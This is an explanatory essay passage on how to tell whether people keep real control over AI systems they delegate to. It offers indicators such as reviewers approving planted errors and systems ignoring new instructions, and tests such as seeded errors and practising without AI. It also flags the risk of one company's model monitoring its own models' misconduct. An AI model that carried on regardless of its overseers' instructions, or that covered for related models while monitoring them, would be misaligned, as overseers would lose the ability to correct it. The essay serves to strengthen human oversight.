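People who delegate tasks to AI have not necessarily lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system and revise the whole arrangement. Observers can check whether those options work in practice.

| Where to look | People still have real influence | Their authority is a formality |
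|---|---|---|
| Staff who approve AI decisions | They catch most errors planted to test them | They approve nearly everything, including the planted errors |
| Essential services | Staff regularly run them without AI | An outage stops the service because nobody remembers how |
| Ministers and company directors | A new instruction soon changes what the AI systems do | The systems carry on much as before, whatever the instruction |
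| Advice to leaders | People or unrelated systems check it | One system proposes a policy, carries it out and reports on the results |
| Elections | A change of government can change how the country uses AI | Parties promise changes, but every government finds them unaffordable |

Reviewers may approve nearly all of an AI's recommendations because the AI is excellent or because they have stopped paying attention. An institution can find out which by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. An army could plant false targets in an exercise, and a software company could plant flaws in code.

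People can test whether they could still take over from AI by practising without it. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the 1990s, then brought them back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 was a much easier test than working without any AI, since customers could still use other companies' models.

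One early warning sign is that Anthropic relied on Claude to review transcripts from the company's own models for misconduct. Using other developers' models for this review would help, provided they did not share Claude's faults.

All these checks cost money and slow work down. Organisations under heavy competitive pressure are the most likely to abandon them and to have delegated too much to AI. Regulators could require the checks in armies, hospitals and power companies, as they do fire drills, while enough staff still know how to do the work themselves.
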